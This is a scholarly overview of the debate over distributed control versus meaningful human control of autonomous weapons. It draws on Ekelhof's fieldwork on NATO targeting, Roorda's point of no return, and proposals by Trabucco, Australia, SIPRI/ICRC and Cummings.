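# Distributed control of autonomous weapons as an alternative to meaningful human control

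## What distributed control means and what it would replace

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by an operator. Since 2013 governments, campaigners and scholars have argued over how much control people must keep over such weapons, mostly under the heading of "meaningful human control". Distributed control is an alternative to meaningful human control or, on some readings, a version of it. It spreads control across many people, procedures and technical limits, from the weapon's design through the planning of an operation to the weapon's use. The person operating the weapon when it strikes is only one of them.

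The idea of distributed control draws heavily on how air forces already use ordinary bombs. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied military targeting, described a typical night mission, which she constructed largely from interviews. An F-16 has to bomb a military compound in heavy cloud and rain, using JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by satellite to a set of coordinates. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, aim points, recommended weapons, a weather forecast and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, which is low. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted and approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound and presses the release switch when a computer suggests it,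 almost certainly without ever seeing the compound. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not even have to ask permission in flight. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or does the legal analysis.

Several people clearly controlled this strike, but whether the pilot did is harder to say. Pressing a switch on a computer's cue hardly looks like an informed decision, yet the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do to it. Ekelhof gives both answers, then suggests that the better question may be how the military organisation controls its critical decisions.

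It matters little whose control counts in the F-16 case, because somebody chose that compound. But when a weapon picks its targets after launch, the planners' decisions may be the only human judgement in the attack, so the question matters a great deal.

### Loops and levels

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to the one in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. States have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This includes guided missiles that fly on their own after launch. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon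 needs no further human action after activation.

The loop terms are useful but rather imprecise. Paul Scharre, writing for Just Security in 2014, observed that a mine and a toaster both leave the human out of the loop once activated, so what matters is which task the machine has taken over. The terms also leave it unclear which human is meant. The F-16 has a pilot in the loop, but the people who chose its target were not in the aircraft.

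In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), the roboticist Noel Sharkey sets out a finer scale of five levels, adapted from research on how people supervise machines. The jurist Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini alter these levels slightly in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* and attach a rule to each. They treat the two highest levels as the default and would let states depart from them only through internationally negotiated exceptions.

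| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | By default |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve it first | By exception: targets that planners fixed in advance, or places such as the high seas where a human confirms that no civilians are present |
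| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can abort | By exception: defending occupied sites or vehicles, for instance against incoming rockets |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks, following goals that people set at planning or activation | Never, if control is to be meaningful |

Sharkey describes level 5 as an attack without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini make small changes to his wording, including adding that people defined the mission goals beforehand. They therefore concede that humans have shaped a level 5 attack, but they still rule it out. Before ruling it out, a defender of distributed control would want to know how tightly those people set the goals, the area and the time limit, and who checked them.

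### Meaningful human control

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the term "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Article 36 was responding to a 2011 doctrine note in which the British Ministry of Defence argued that once a drone could find a target and report it to a supervisor, letting it fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the system properly assessed the legal principles.

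Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that people must keep meaningful control over each individual attack, and set out three minimum requirements. The operator and others who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, why each object was proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects in that area. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

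These demands rest on three duties in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to them. No formula fixes the point at which harm becomes excessive, so Article 36 thought it a mistake to treat proportionality as a problem that better software might solve.

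Both sides of the later dispute can find support in the 2013 paper. It accepts that some human will always set the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission but adds that this alone is clearly not enough, which counts against distributed control. The paper also calls for planners as well as operators to have information, and for everyone who assessed or executed the attack to be accountable, so it never treats control as the operator's alone. In November of that year, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) argued that an operator's involvement is not enough by itself either, since a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but exercises no meaningful control.

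The phrase then spread without an agreed meaning. UNIDIR noticed within a year or so that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control of the weapon, of its critical functions or of each attack. Some thought a human must make every decision to attack, while others thought reliable and predictable design could provide the control. States have still not settled this. The UN drafts now use the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which the United States opposes, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). A UN conference in November 2026 ended in an agreement to keep talking, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

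### Distributed control, in three versions

In the ICRC post, Ekelhof proposed that what people call meaningful human control is better understood as distributed control, "spread across a range of individuals (and sometimes technologies)" who work in different phases of the targeting cycle. This cycle is the military sequence of setting objectives, developing and approving targets, choosing weapons, attacking and assessing the result. During it, people also estimate collateral damage, weigh proportionality and impose restrictions on the operation. Many of these decisions have no direct causal link to a weapon, since staff may approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use.

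Ekelhof (2018) gives the same account at length in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, which draws on fieldwork with more than fifty military practitioners. Ekelhof also warns that each link in the chain constrains the links after it. If a developer's or an analyst's software determines what people later in the chain see, they have less control, and an armed force that has not thought this through may end up with nobody accountable. So control can be distributed badly, and the involvement of many people does not show that they controlled anything.

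Ekelhof's formulation covers only the targeting cycle. The broader proposal covers the weapon's whole life cycle, from design, testing and legal review to investigation after its use. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, describes similar layers of control before, during and after the use of force.

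People who talk about distributed control may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. The differences are clear in a case where everyone involved at earlier stages did their job well, but nobody looks at the attack itself before the weapon strikes.

On what one can call the replacement version, that may be perfectly acceptable, and meaningful human control is the wrong test to apply. An early argument in this direction came from Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, who concluded that states could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations, provided that they followed steps like NATO's and that humans still decided when and how to employ the weapon. A recent relative is more open about discarding the old term. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want the machine to act within a commander's stated intent,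 as a trusted subordinate would. They take meaningful human control to require direct oversight and a capacity to intervene, and find it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit them in that way. (Their model runs through a chain of command, so it covers only part of what distributed control covers.)

In the interpretive version, meaningful human control remains the standard, and distributed control is the right way to interpret it. Whether the supposed case passes then depends on whether the organisation's control as a whole reaches the threshold. Dutch policy took this approach with its "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. In a retrospective essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff likewise describes human control as the whole set of structures that people create to manage the conduct of war.

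The case fails outright on the additive version, which requires a human judgement about each attack as well as the earlier and later layers. Roff and Moyes call for this in their 2016 paper. They write that orders from the operational or strategic level cannot replace control at the tactical level, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

Roff can therefore be cited for two versions, and so can Ekelhof. Ekelhof's post describes meaningful human control as neither the only nor necessarily the best approach, but a few lines later allows that it could still mark the threshold of acceptable behaviour if viewed through the lens of distributed control. Quoting either of them in favour of "distributed control" settles little without knowing which claim the quotation is meant to support.

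### The single-operator model

Both the replacement and the interpretive versions are willing to give up the single-operator model, which requires that one identifiable person approve each attack, or be able to stop it, while the weapon is in use. Levels 1 to 4 on the ladder can satisfy this rule, but level 5 cannot. The rule does not require the operator to do everything, and its defenders also want good intelligence, training and design. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for example, devote a good part of their report to training and design, and deny only that these are a "panacea".

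The main reason for the model is that someone must judge each specific attack at the time it takes place. Sharkey's paper, which also circulates as ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, describes the ideal as a commander or operator who is fully aware of the target area at that time and can react to whatever has changed since the planning. In one of its examples, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until a glance around shows that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. Sharkey uses the example to illustrate hasty human judgement, so it doesn't prove that operators get such cases right. But a planner working the day before could not have known about the wolf.

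The worry is greater for loitering weapons, which circle for long periods in search of a target, because the conditions that justified activating them may no longer hold when they find one. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the state still owes the civilians below a duty of care but no longer has an agent who can influence what happens to them. They report that the ICRC also rejected the wider loop as an inadequate account of the human control that the law requires.

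Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer from this wording that humans must take precautions for each attack. A defender of distributed control can point out that the phrase mentions planners first. How much human control the article requires then depends largely on how large an "attack" may be, which the law does not define in practical terms. If one attack can include scattered objects over a wide area and many hours, a single approval covers all of them, and the single-operator model requires hardly any control. Roff and Moyes anticipated this problem, and wanted a requirement of human control partly to keep the meaning of "attack" from expanding.

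The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that requiring a positive human action before each attack gives up the added advantage of autonomy, since human decisions at that stage can be slower and prone to mistakes. An operator who must approve or veto attacks also needs a working link to the weapon, and Hepworth and colleagues note that an enemy can jam or degrade that link.

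The rule also fits current practice less well than one might expect. The F-16 pilot technically satisfied it, because a named person released the bomb and could have declined to, but the fresh judgement the rule is meant to secure was mostly missing. The case is not unusual. UNIDIR records Scharre's finding that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons fail one proposed set of minimum standards for meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond by asking less of the operator when planners have fixed the target in advance. The operator must only confirm that nothing has changed on the ground that would make the attack unlawful. But at night, above cloud and heavy rain, the pilot could hardly have confirmed even that from the cockpit.

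## What fieldwork on military targeting shows

Headquarters staff did nearly all the checking behind that strike before take-off. The debate on autonomous weapons had mostly overlooked these people, and Ekelhof studied them in research commissioned by the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs. She talked with more than fifty practitioners, took part in targeting courses, conferences and wargames, and observed simulations and exercises. Her sources included commanders, legal advisers, intelligence officers, "targeteers", who develop targets, and "weaponeers", who match weapons to them. The ICRC post and *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* both appeared in 2018. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) repeated the post's argument in an academic journal, and she finished her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War*, at the end of 2019.

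Research of this kind is much better suited to finding out how NATO forces divide up the work than how well they do it. The interviewees are anonymous, the Dutch defence ministry cleared the material for release, and neither the post nor the 2018 article gives figures for how often staff skip a check or get a target wrong. Ekelhof put together the F-16 mission as a typical case, and no investigator later checked what the bombs had hit.

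### Who decides what in NATO's targeting cycle

NATO organises targeting in six phases. Its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) replaced the edition that Ekelhof used, but keeps the same phases and moves only a few decisions between them.

Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, decides whether to intervene, sets the political aims and approves "target sets", broad categories such as air defences or military supplies. The commander of the joint force runs the campaign and needs the Council's approval to attack anything outside those sets.

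In phase 1, this commander works with the commanders of the air, land, naval and special forces to turn the political aims into military objectives, and sets limits on collateral damage. Vague guidance here causes trouble in all the later phases. Ekelhof cites a US Air Force warning that staff absorbed in daily detail can fall into "blind target servicing", striking listed targets without much thought about why.

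In phase 2, people pick particular targets. Analysts study a whole enemy system to find its most important parts, which can take many months. Ekelhof's example is an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the plant. The staff then vet the target by checking whether the intelligence is correct and whether the object does what the analysts think it does. They also validate it by asking whether an attack would be lawful, serve the commander's objectives and comply with the rules of engagement, and what would happen if the target were left alone. NATO now leaves vetting to the individual nations and has its own intelligence staff check the quality of the evidence. A board chaired by the commander or a delegate validates the targets, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff.

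In phase 3, weaponeers recommend a weapon and certified analysts estimate the collateral damage. The analysts consider where the target is and how close it is to anything civilian, then check whether a different weapon or time of attack would reduce the harm. NATO uses the American method for these estimates. The estimate aids the commander, who still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

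The commander gives final approval in phase 4 and assigns each target to one of the forces. The approved list is a formal order to engage. If the staff have found no way to mitigate the expected collateral damage, they brief the commander, who can approve or cancel the attack.

Phase 5 covers detailed planning and the attack. The assigned unit repeats much the same steps in finer detail, down to the direction of attack and how fragments will spread. The people who carry out the attack keep some responsibility, because they must call it off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In phase 6 the staff assess the results and feed them back into phase 1. The results can be hard to assess from the air, and it may take people on the ground to establish whether civilians died.

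Ekelhof places most target selection in phase 2, and no weapon leaves an aircraft until late in phase 5. The debate on autonomous weapons has nevertheless concentrated on phase 5, because it treats selecting and attacking targets as functions of the weapon. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that targeting is 85 to 90 per cent an intelligence job, though this is only one insider's estimate. At UNIDIR, she and Persi Paoli later charted the same decisions in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (2020), sorting them into strategic, operational and tactical levels.

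### The F-16 mission, step by step

Within phase 5, air crews follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. (NATO's current version adds "exploit" before "assess", a step in which staff look for opportunities the attack has created.) The sequence is the same for planned and unplanned attacks, but in the ICRC post's example the pilot has very little left to do at most steps.

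| Step | What it normally involves | What the F-16 pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting a possible target | Flies towards coordinates that are already in the system |
| Fix | Locating the target exactly and identifying it with sensors | Relies on the earlier approval and on the aircraft's systems, since cloud and rain hide the compound |
| Track | Watching the target and any civilians nearby until the attack | Almost nothing, because a compound does not move |
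| Target | Checking the law, the restrictions and the collateral damage, and getting final approval | Loads the coordinates and the bomb's impact course, angle and velocity |
| Engage | Releasing the weapon | Presses the switch when the computer suggests it |
| Assess | Judging the effects | Reports what little can be seen, which others may have to supplement |

Nearly everything in the pilot's briefing package comes from phases 2 to 4. Intelligence staff described the compound, weaponeers recommended the bombs, and analysts estimated the civilian harm. Legal advisers gave their advice in phase 2, when headquarters validated the target.

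The pilot never checks whether the intelligence is right, the compound is still in military use, the estimate of civilian harm is sound or the attack is proportionate. The estimated harm is low only if the strike follows the planners' precautions, so the pilot protects civilians mainly by flying the mission as planned. For everything else, the pilot has to trust the chain of command, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance.

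This was planned, or "deliberate", targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up unexpectedly, or that staff knew about but had not found or selected in time. *A choking(?) engine of war* (Danielsson and Ljungkvist, 2022) says planned targeting normally takes 24 to 72 hours and dynamic targeting 24 hours or less, though the analysis behind a planned target may be much older. It borrows a rule of thumb from the geographer Craig Jones that a target is deliberate if the pilot hears about it before boarding the aircraft and dynamic if the orders come after take-off.

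Pilots may sometimes exercise more control in dynamic targeting, where much less happens beforehand. But Ekelhof reports that a pilot may set off knowing only which area to patrol and when. Controllers then pass on only what the pilot needs to attack effectively, which may not include the type of target or the reason for attacking it.

### What Ekelhof infers

Ekelhof concludes from this that control over force is already distributed, and that it is a mistake to test for it by looking at the operator alone. Her example creates a dilemma for anyone who does, though she does not present it as one. If Article 36's rule that pressing a fire button on cue is not enough is applied strictly to the F-16 pilot, an ordinary strike from a crewed aircraft would fail, even though its target is lawful and the risk to civilians is low. Under a lenient reading, the pilot need only know what the target is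 and what the bomb will do, and the strike passes. But everything the pilot knows on those points came from the package, so the lenient reading mostly tests the staff's work.

It is less clear how many people ever wanted that. In the retrospective for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff denies that the earliest version of meaningful human control required physical control over the weapon, and points to later work that included processes and doctrine as well. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, the concept now covers a weapon's design as well as the operator's authorisation. Ekelhof was right that discussion at the UN tended to centre on the operator, and it still does. The Modern War Institute article uses a case in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and everyone then asks about the operator's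 control, which the article calls the wrong question. Still, a supporter of the additive version, who wants a judgement about each attack in addition to the earlier layers, can accept everything Ekelhof found.

### Roorda's point of no return

Roorda had reached a similar view in 2015 by reading NATO's doctrine rather than watching people apply it. He thanks Ekelhof for comments on the draft, so their agreement is not entirely independent. He argues that no rule of international humanitarian law requires the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh proportionality. The law requires attacks to have lawful effects, and people can ensure this through how they use a weapon as well as through what it can do.

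Every attack also has a moment after which nobody can influence its direct effects. For a sniper, it comes when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a machine that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires on those it recognises, it comes when the machine sets off. Whoever lets the attack pass this point must be convinced that the expected effects will be lawful. They therefore need to know the situation, how the weapon behaves, how things may change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require.

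A commander who isn't convinced can wait, cancel or tighten the limits. Roorda lists many possible limits. The commander can shrink the area, shorten the time, name more specific targets or allow only types of target that don't resemble the civilian objects nearby. Troops can also seal off the area or warn the people in it. A weapon therefore only has to be good enough for the situation in which people use it. Roorda points out that a more sophisticated weapon may end up under tighter restrictions than a simple one, because commanders find it harder to predict.

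Roorda's and Ekelhof's work can often be used to support the same side, but they disagree about whether one person makes the decisive choice. Roorda relies heavily on what he calls the central decision, which one person makes at the point of no return. Ekelhof doubts that there is usually such a decision, because discretion is spread across the process. If she is right, the person who launches the weapon may depend on other people's work as much as the F-16 pilot did, and Roorda's requirement that this person be convinced could be met by trusting the contents of a folder. Roorda's view does at least make clear whom to question afterwards.

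### Does current practice deserve to be the standard?

The fact that armed forces already work this way doesn't show that they should. *Meaning-less Human Control* makes this objection with evidence from a different kind of weapon. It draws on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a closer analysis of four that were involved in failures, and concludes that practice has created an unspoken norm that treats a reduced role for the operator as appropriate. Nobody negotiated this norm, and it undercuts the attempt at the UN to agree on a rule openly, so people who take this view see existing practice as the problem.

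Ekelhof herself provides some evidence for the objection. Three times since the late 1990s, in the Balkans, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State, NATO members overestimated their capacity to prepare targets and ran out of prepared targets within weeks or even days. American analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the video that drones collected. Targeting staff come from different services and countries, with different training and languages, and she acknowledges that they make mistakes. Danielsson and Ljungkvist, who studied the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely through "lessons learned" reports, go further and regard the six phases as the military's own idealised picture of targeting. In the confusion of a real operation, the phases overlap or run in parallel, and people sometimes skip steps.

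A defender of distributed control can accept all this, because the faults on the list lie in planning and intelligence, and even the closest study of the pilot's role would reveal none of them. Ekelhof cites work on drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. It found that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. So even reformers who think current practice is poor have reason to look beyond the operator.

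This is a good reply, but it shows only where to look for control. It doesn't establish how much control is enough or give a reason to do without a human judgement at the moment of attack. The fieldwork therefore supports the interpretive version of distributed control more than the replacement version. Supporting replacement would require evidence that the earlier layers are reliable enough to control an attack on their own, which interviews about how the process works cannot provide.

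The earlier layers are also changing. When Ekelhof did her research, the Pentagon had just started Project Maven to label drone video automatically. At least three technicians were needed to monitor and report on a single video feed, and analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on tasks such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. She wanted the debate to move from autonomous weapons to "autonomous targeting", since software that shapes the target list can matter as much as software that releases the bomb. Better analysis could well give planners more control than they had before. But if planners are supposed to make up for the absence of an operator's judgement, and they rely on labels that nobody has time to check, humans will have much less control than their official roles imply.

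### A convenient example

The F-16 mission has a fixed target, a low risk to civilians and a large staff with time to prepare. Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, a paper on US Air Force command, writes that the past three decades were spent in "largely permissive environments". An air force that has to fight for control of the sky, with damaged communications and moving targets, will not always be able to prepare like this. Danielsson and Ljungkvist note that targeting has already been shifting towards the dynamic kind.

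Ekelhof's 2018 article deals mainly with planned targeting, and it leaves out self-defence because no elaborate targeting process takes place there. That limit is reasonable for a study of targeting, but it means the research covers least the situations in which machines already do the most. The excluded systems include the Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome, all of which can detect, evaluate and engage incoming threats by themselves. They are about the closest things to autonomous weapons that armed forces have used for any length of time. NATO likewise exempts close combat from its targeting procedures, and recognises a category of "combat engagement" for attacks too urgent even for dynamic targeting.

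One reply is that even a hurried process has layers. For time-sensitive targets, such as a mobile missile launcher that may soon drive off, NATO has the commander decide in advance which kinds of target qualify, who may approve an attack and how much collateral damage is acceptable. Planners thus exercise control over a target that nobody has found yet, much as they would have to for an autonomous weapon. Time pressure is also a problem for the single-operator model, since a pilot may know little about a dynamic target.

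Even so, there are fewer checks in a hurried attack, and NATO allows commanders to accept more risk for time-sensitive targets. It seems fairest to treat the whole argument as conditional, as Roorda does when he limits his conclusion to a state that follows steps like NATO's. NATO itself has had trouble meeting this condition, because the months of analysis need to start in peacetime and states are reluctant to be caught preparing targets in countries with which they have no conflict. The alliance has since set up a centre at RAF Molesworth in England that produces target material both during and outside crises. An armed force with no comparable staff cannot use the F-16 example to defend its own autonomous weapons.

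### A place or a kind of object

The most serious difficulty is that people choose where a guided bomb goes. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) concerns weapons for which those who plan or decide on an attack do not specify when and where force will be applied. Instead, they approve a target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, and the weapon applies force when its sensors find a match. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes that states focus on this process, whatever the machine looks like.

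NATO defines positive identification, which must precede any attack, as establishing both what the target does and where it is. The collateral damage estimate also depends on location. In the F-16 case, the staff knew what the target did and where it was before take-off. If they send a weapon to search a valley for tanks, they know what kind of object they want to hit but not where it will be, so nobody can say how many civilians are near a particular tank until the weapon has found it.

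Roorda's account of the cycle contains the same distinction. Staff may develop a specific target, such as vehicle X at location Y, or approve only a set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a member of the set turns up, they must collect more data and get approval before attacking it. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its profile skips that step, so NATO's process, as Roorda describes it, would have to change before it could govern such a weapon. Combat engagement is not a precedent, because although troops under fire don't ask permission for each attack, a soldier on the spot still judges what to shoot at.

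Roorda's planning limits provide the best answer, because commanders can check the area when they cannot check each object. If the only things in the valley that resemble a tank are enemy tanks, and no civilians live or travel near any place a tank could be, it hardly matters which tank the weapon finds first. The bomb depended on a similar assumption. The staff approved the compound before take-off, and as far as the example shows, nobody looked at it again before the bomb arrived.

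The assumption about the bomb concerned one place on one night, but for the searching weapon it has to hold throughout the area for as long as the weapon is active. Planners might manage that for an hour over empty desert. They would struggle with a valley full of farms, where a tractor may produce much the same sensor reading as a military vehicle, and where people who were indoors when the planners checked will be out on the roads by morning.

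## Frameworks for placing control across a weapon's life

A weapon may misidentify a tractor as a military vehicle partly because of choices engineers made years before anyone planned the mission. NATO's targeting cycle starts too late to include those engineers. Several frameworks therefore extend control back to the weapon's design and forward to the inquiry after an attack. They differ over who acts, what that person knows at the time and whether they could stop the weapon if something were wrong.

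### Developers, commanders and operators

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, treats human control as a series of judgements that different people make throughout a weapon's life, rather than one act by the person who fires it. She wrote three articles on this subject for the journal *International Law Studies* and summarised them in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security. The first article covers design and development, and the later ones cover commanders and operators.

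Developers act first, choosing the machine-learning technique, compiling and cleaning the training data, setting the bounds on the weapon's behaviour and designing the operator's screen. If the data are unrepresentative, the weapon may misidentify targets systematically. In her Modern War Institute article about the six dead noncombatants, Trabucco points out that operators may react differently to a screen showing a 95 per cent chance that a target is an enemy than to one showing a 5 per cent chance that it isn't. Developers know the technology better than anyone after them will, but they know little about the particular war it will be used in. If lawyers join only at the end, engineers will already have settled important questions of humanitarian law through their technical choices.

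Lawyers have a formal power to stop a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon at all, which gives them the simplest power to stop the process. They can set limits of the kind Roorda listed, on area, target type and time, and they write the weapon's rules of engagement. They also train their units, test the weapon in the field, oversee updates and ensure a new legal review if an update changes the weapon substantially. They lack complete information, because no test programme can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Trabucco expects experts to tell commanders where a weapon is likely to fail, but she doesn't expect commanders to learn to code, just as they don't now study the physics of bullets.

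In her account, operators guide the weapon by authorising updates or adjustments, observe what it does, and terminate an attack that is about to break the law or exceed the mission's limits. Yet she writes that in some ways they have "the least amount of 'control'" of anyone involved. The weapon may act too fast for them to follow, or do nothing for so many hours that their attention drifts. They may trust it too readily, and a poor interface can hide the weapon's uncertainty or limit their ability to override it.

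This is plausible if control means influence over what the weapon generally does. A developer's choice affects every weapon of that type, while an operator's choice affects at most one attack. But if something happens after launch that nobody planned for, the operator is the only person on Trabucco's list who can still respond. She acknowledges this by calling operators the final safeguard, though not the only one.

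Trabucco's stages show where people exercise judgement better than they measure how much they exercise. In the Modern War Institute article, she expressly declines to claim that the stages together amount to meaningful human control, and in the later essay she leaves open which levels of autonomy suit which uses. A supporter of any of the three versions of distributed control could adopt her scheme. The scheme also gives operators the authority to approve updates and makes commanders oversee them, so an armed force using it would have to decide which of the two can refuse an update.

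### Australia's nine stages

In March 2019 Australia submitted a working paper on its "System of Control" to the Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiate on autonomous weapons. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, list its nine stages:

1. Legal and policy framework
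2. Design and development
3. Testing, evaluation and review
4. Acceptance, training and certification
5. Pre-deployment selection
6. Weapon use parameters
7. Pre-deployment certification and training
8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force
9. After-action evaluation

Lauren Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses a rifle to illustrate how control is distributed across a weapon's life. Before a soldier fires the rifle, the government has decided to buy that model, testers have confirmed that it performs as expected and lawfully, and instructors have taught the soldier how to use it and what its limits are. Orders then restrict when the soldier may shoot. Results from the last stage feed back into all the others, and the whole process may take decades.

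An earlier stage can compensate for what a later one cannot do. Proportionality is the hard case because the military value of a strike changes with place, time and the state of the battle. If a weapon cannot assess those things, programmers or commanders can bar it in advance from any strike that depends on them. On this reasoning, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully kill without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. None of the nine titles mentions supervision during an attack. Sanders still presents the system as a way to put meaningful human control into practice, so it belongs with the interpretive version.

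She is also its most useful critic. The system mostly describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so it is easy to adopt, and equally easy to adopt in name only. With responsibility spread over nine stages, people at each stage may assume that legal compliance is someone else's responsibility.

The larger gap is the lack of standards. A reviewer can test a bullet by counting how often it hits a target at a given distance. With an autonomous weapon, the reviewer has to judge whether the software recognises the right objects reliably enough, and whether it can call off a strike when something else appears within the warhead's radius. Sanders regards how reliable the software must be as a policy decision that states have hardly begun to discuss. States also have to decide which legal rules depend so much on context that a human must apply them in real time. Australia had not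 made these decisions when Sanders wrote.

### Limits on the weapon, the place and the interaction

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the ICRC, focuses on a weapon's effects. A weapon that searches for its targets creates uncertainty about what it will strike, and the report proposes combining three kinds of control to reduce that uncertainty.

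Designers and commanders can limit the weapon by restricting its targets, task, area, running time and effects, and by building in ways to deactivate it. Commanders can also control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it is active. Operators can supervise the weapon and intervene. The user must have enough control to be reasonably certain of the effects and able to limit them as the law requires. Unlike nine stages without standards, this requirement at least gives a commander a reason to refuse to use a weapon, although "reasonably certain" can be interpreted broadly.

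According to UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces* (2022), these controls had become widely accepted as practical limits on autonomous weapons. The UN draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), likewise mentions limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

People who accept the SIPRI and ICRC controls still disagree about whether tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings can make up for having no operator. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* restates these controls but denies that human input at earlier stages can replace control during an attack. It adds that autonomous weapons may have to work at human speed, which would remove much of their military appeal. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, wants people to understand the situation and have options to intervene both in design and in use.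 Its example is a counterattack on the source of enemy fire, where somebody must find out what is there and make a legal judgement before using force.

A working paper submitted to the CCW GGE on LAWS (2019) casts doubt on both human supervision and operational limits. It treats supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon as minimum requirements but warns that even timely intervention is "no panacea". Limits on task, time and area may reduce unpredictability somewhat, but control software based on machine learning adds its own. A commander who confines the weapon to a small area may still not know what kinds of mistakes it will make there.

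### Certifying the weapon instead of supervising each use

Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the search for control at the moment of attack is a distraction. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes the pilot's part in a planned strike much as Ekelhof did. She adds that some weapons send back pictures until impact, which gives the pilot a few moments to redirect the weapon, but she doubts that anyone judges well in those moments.

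Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. First, a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed force then have to show, by rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets significantly better than humans would in similar circumstances. The weapon must also cope with unexpected events, follow the rules of engagement and resist hacking. Withholding either certificate stops the process. Cummings would also end the indemnity that protects US manufacturers from liability for accidents on the battlefield, which would give them a strong reason not to certify a bad weapon. She believes there would be an obligation to use a weapon that passed.

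In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes for fixed, well-mapped targets, which are a small share of all targets. Weapons that used machine learning to recognise moving targets were far from passing in 2019, when an image classifier could fail on a bus lying on its side. Vision systems have changed a great deal since then. The more lasting problem is that, as she admitted, engineers did not know how to predict when such a system would err, and certification is supposed to show that they can.

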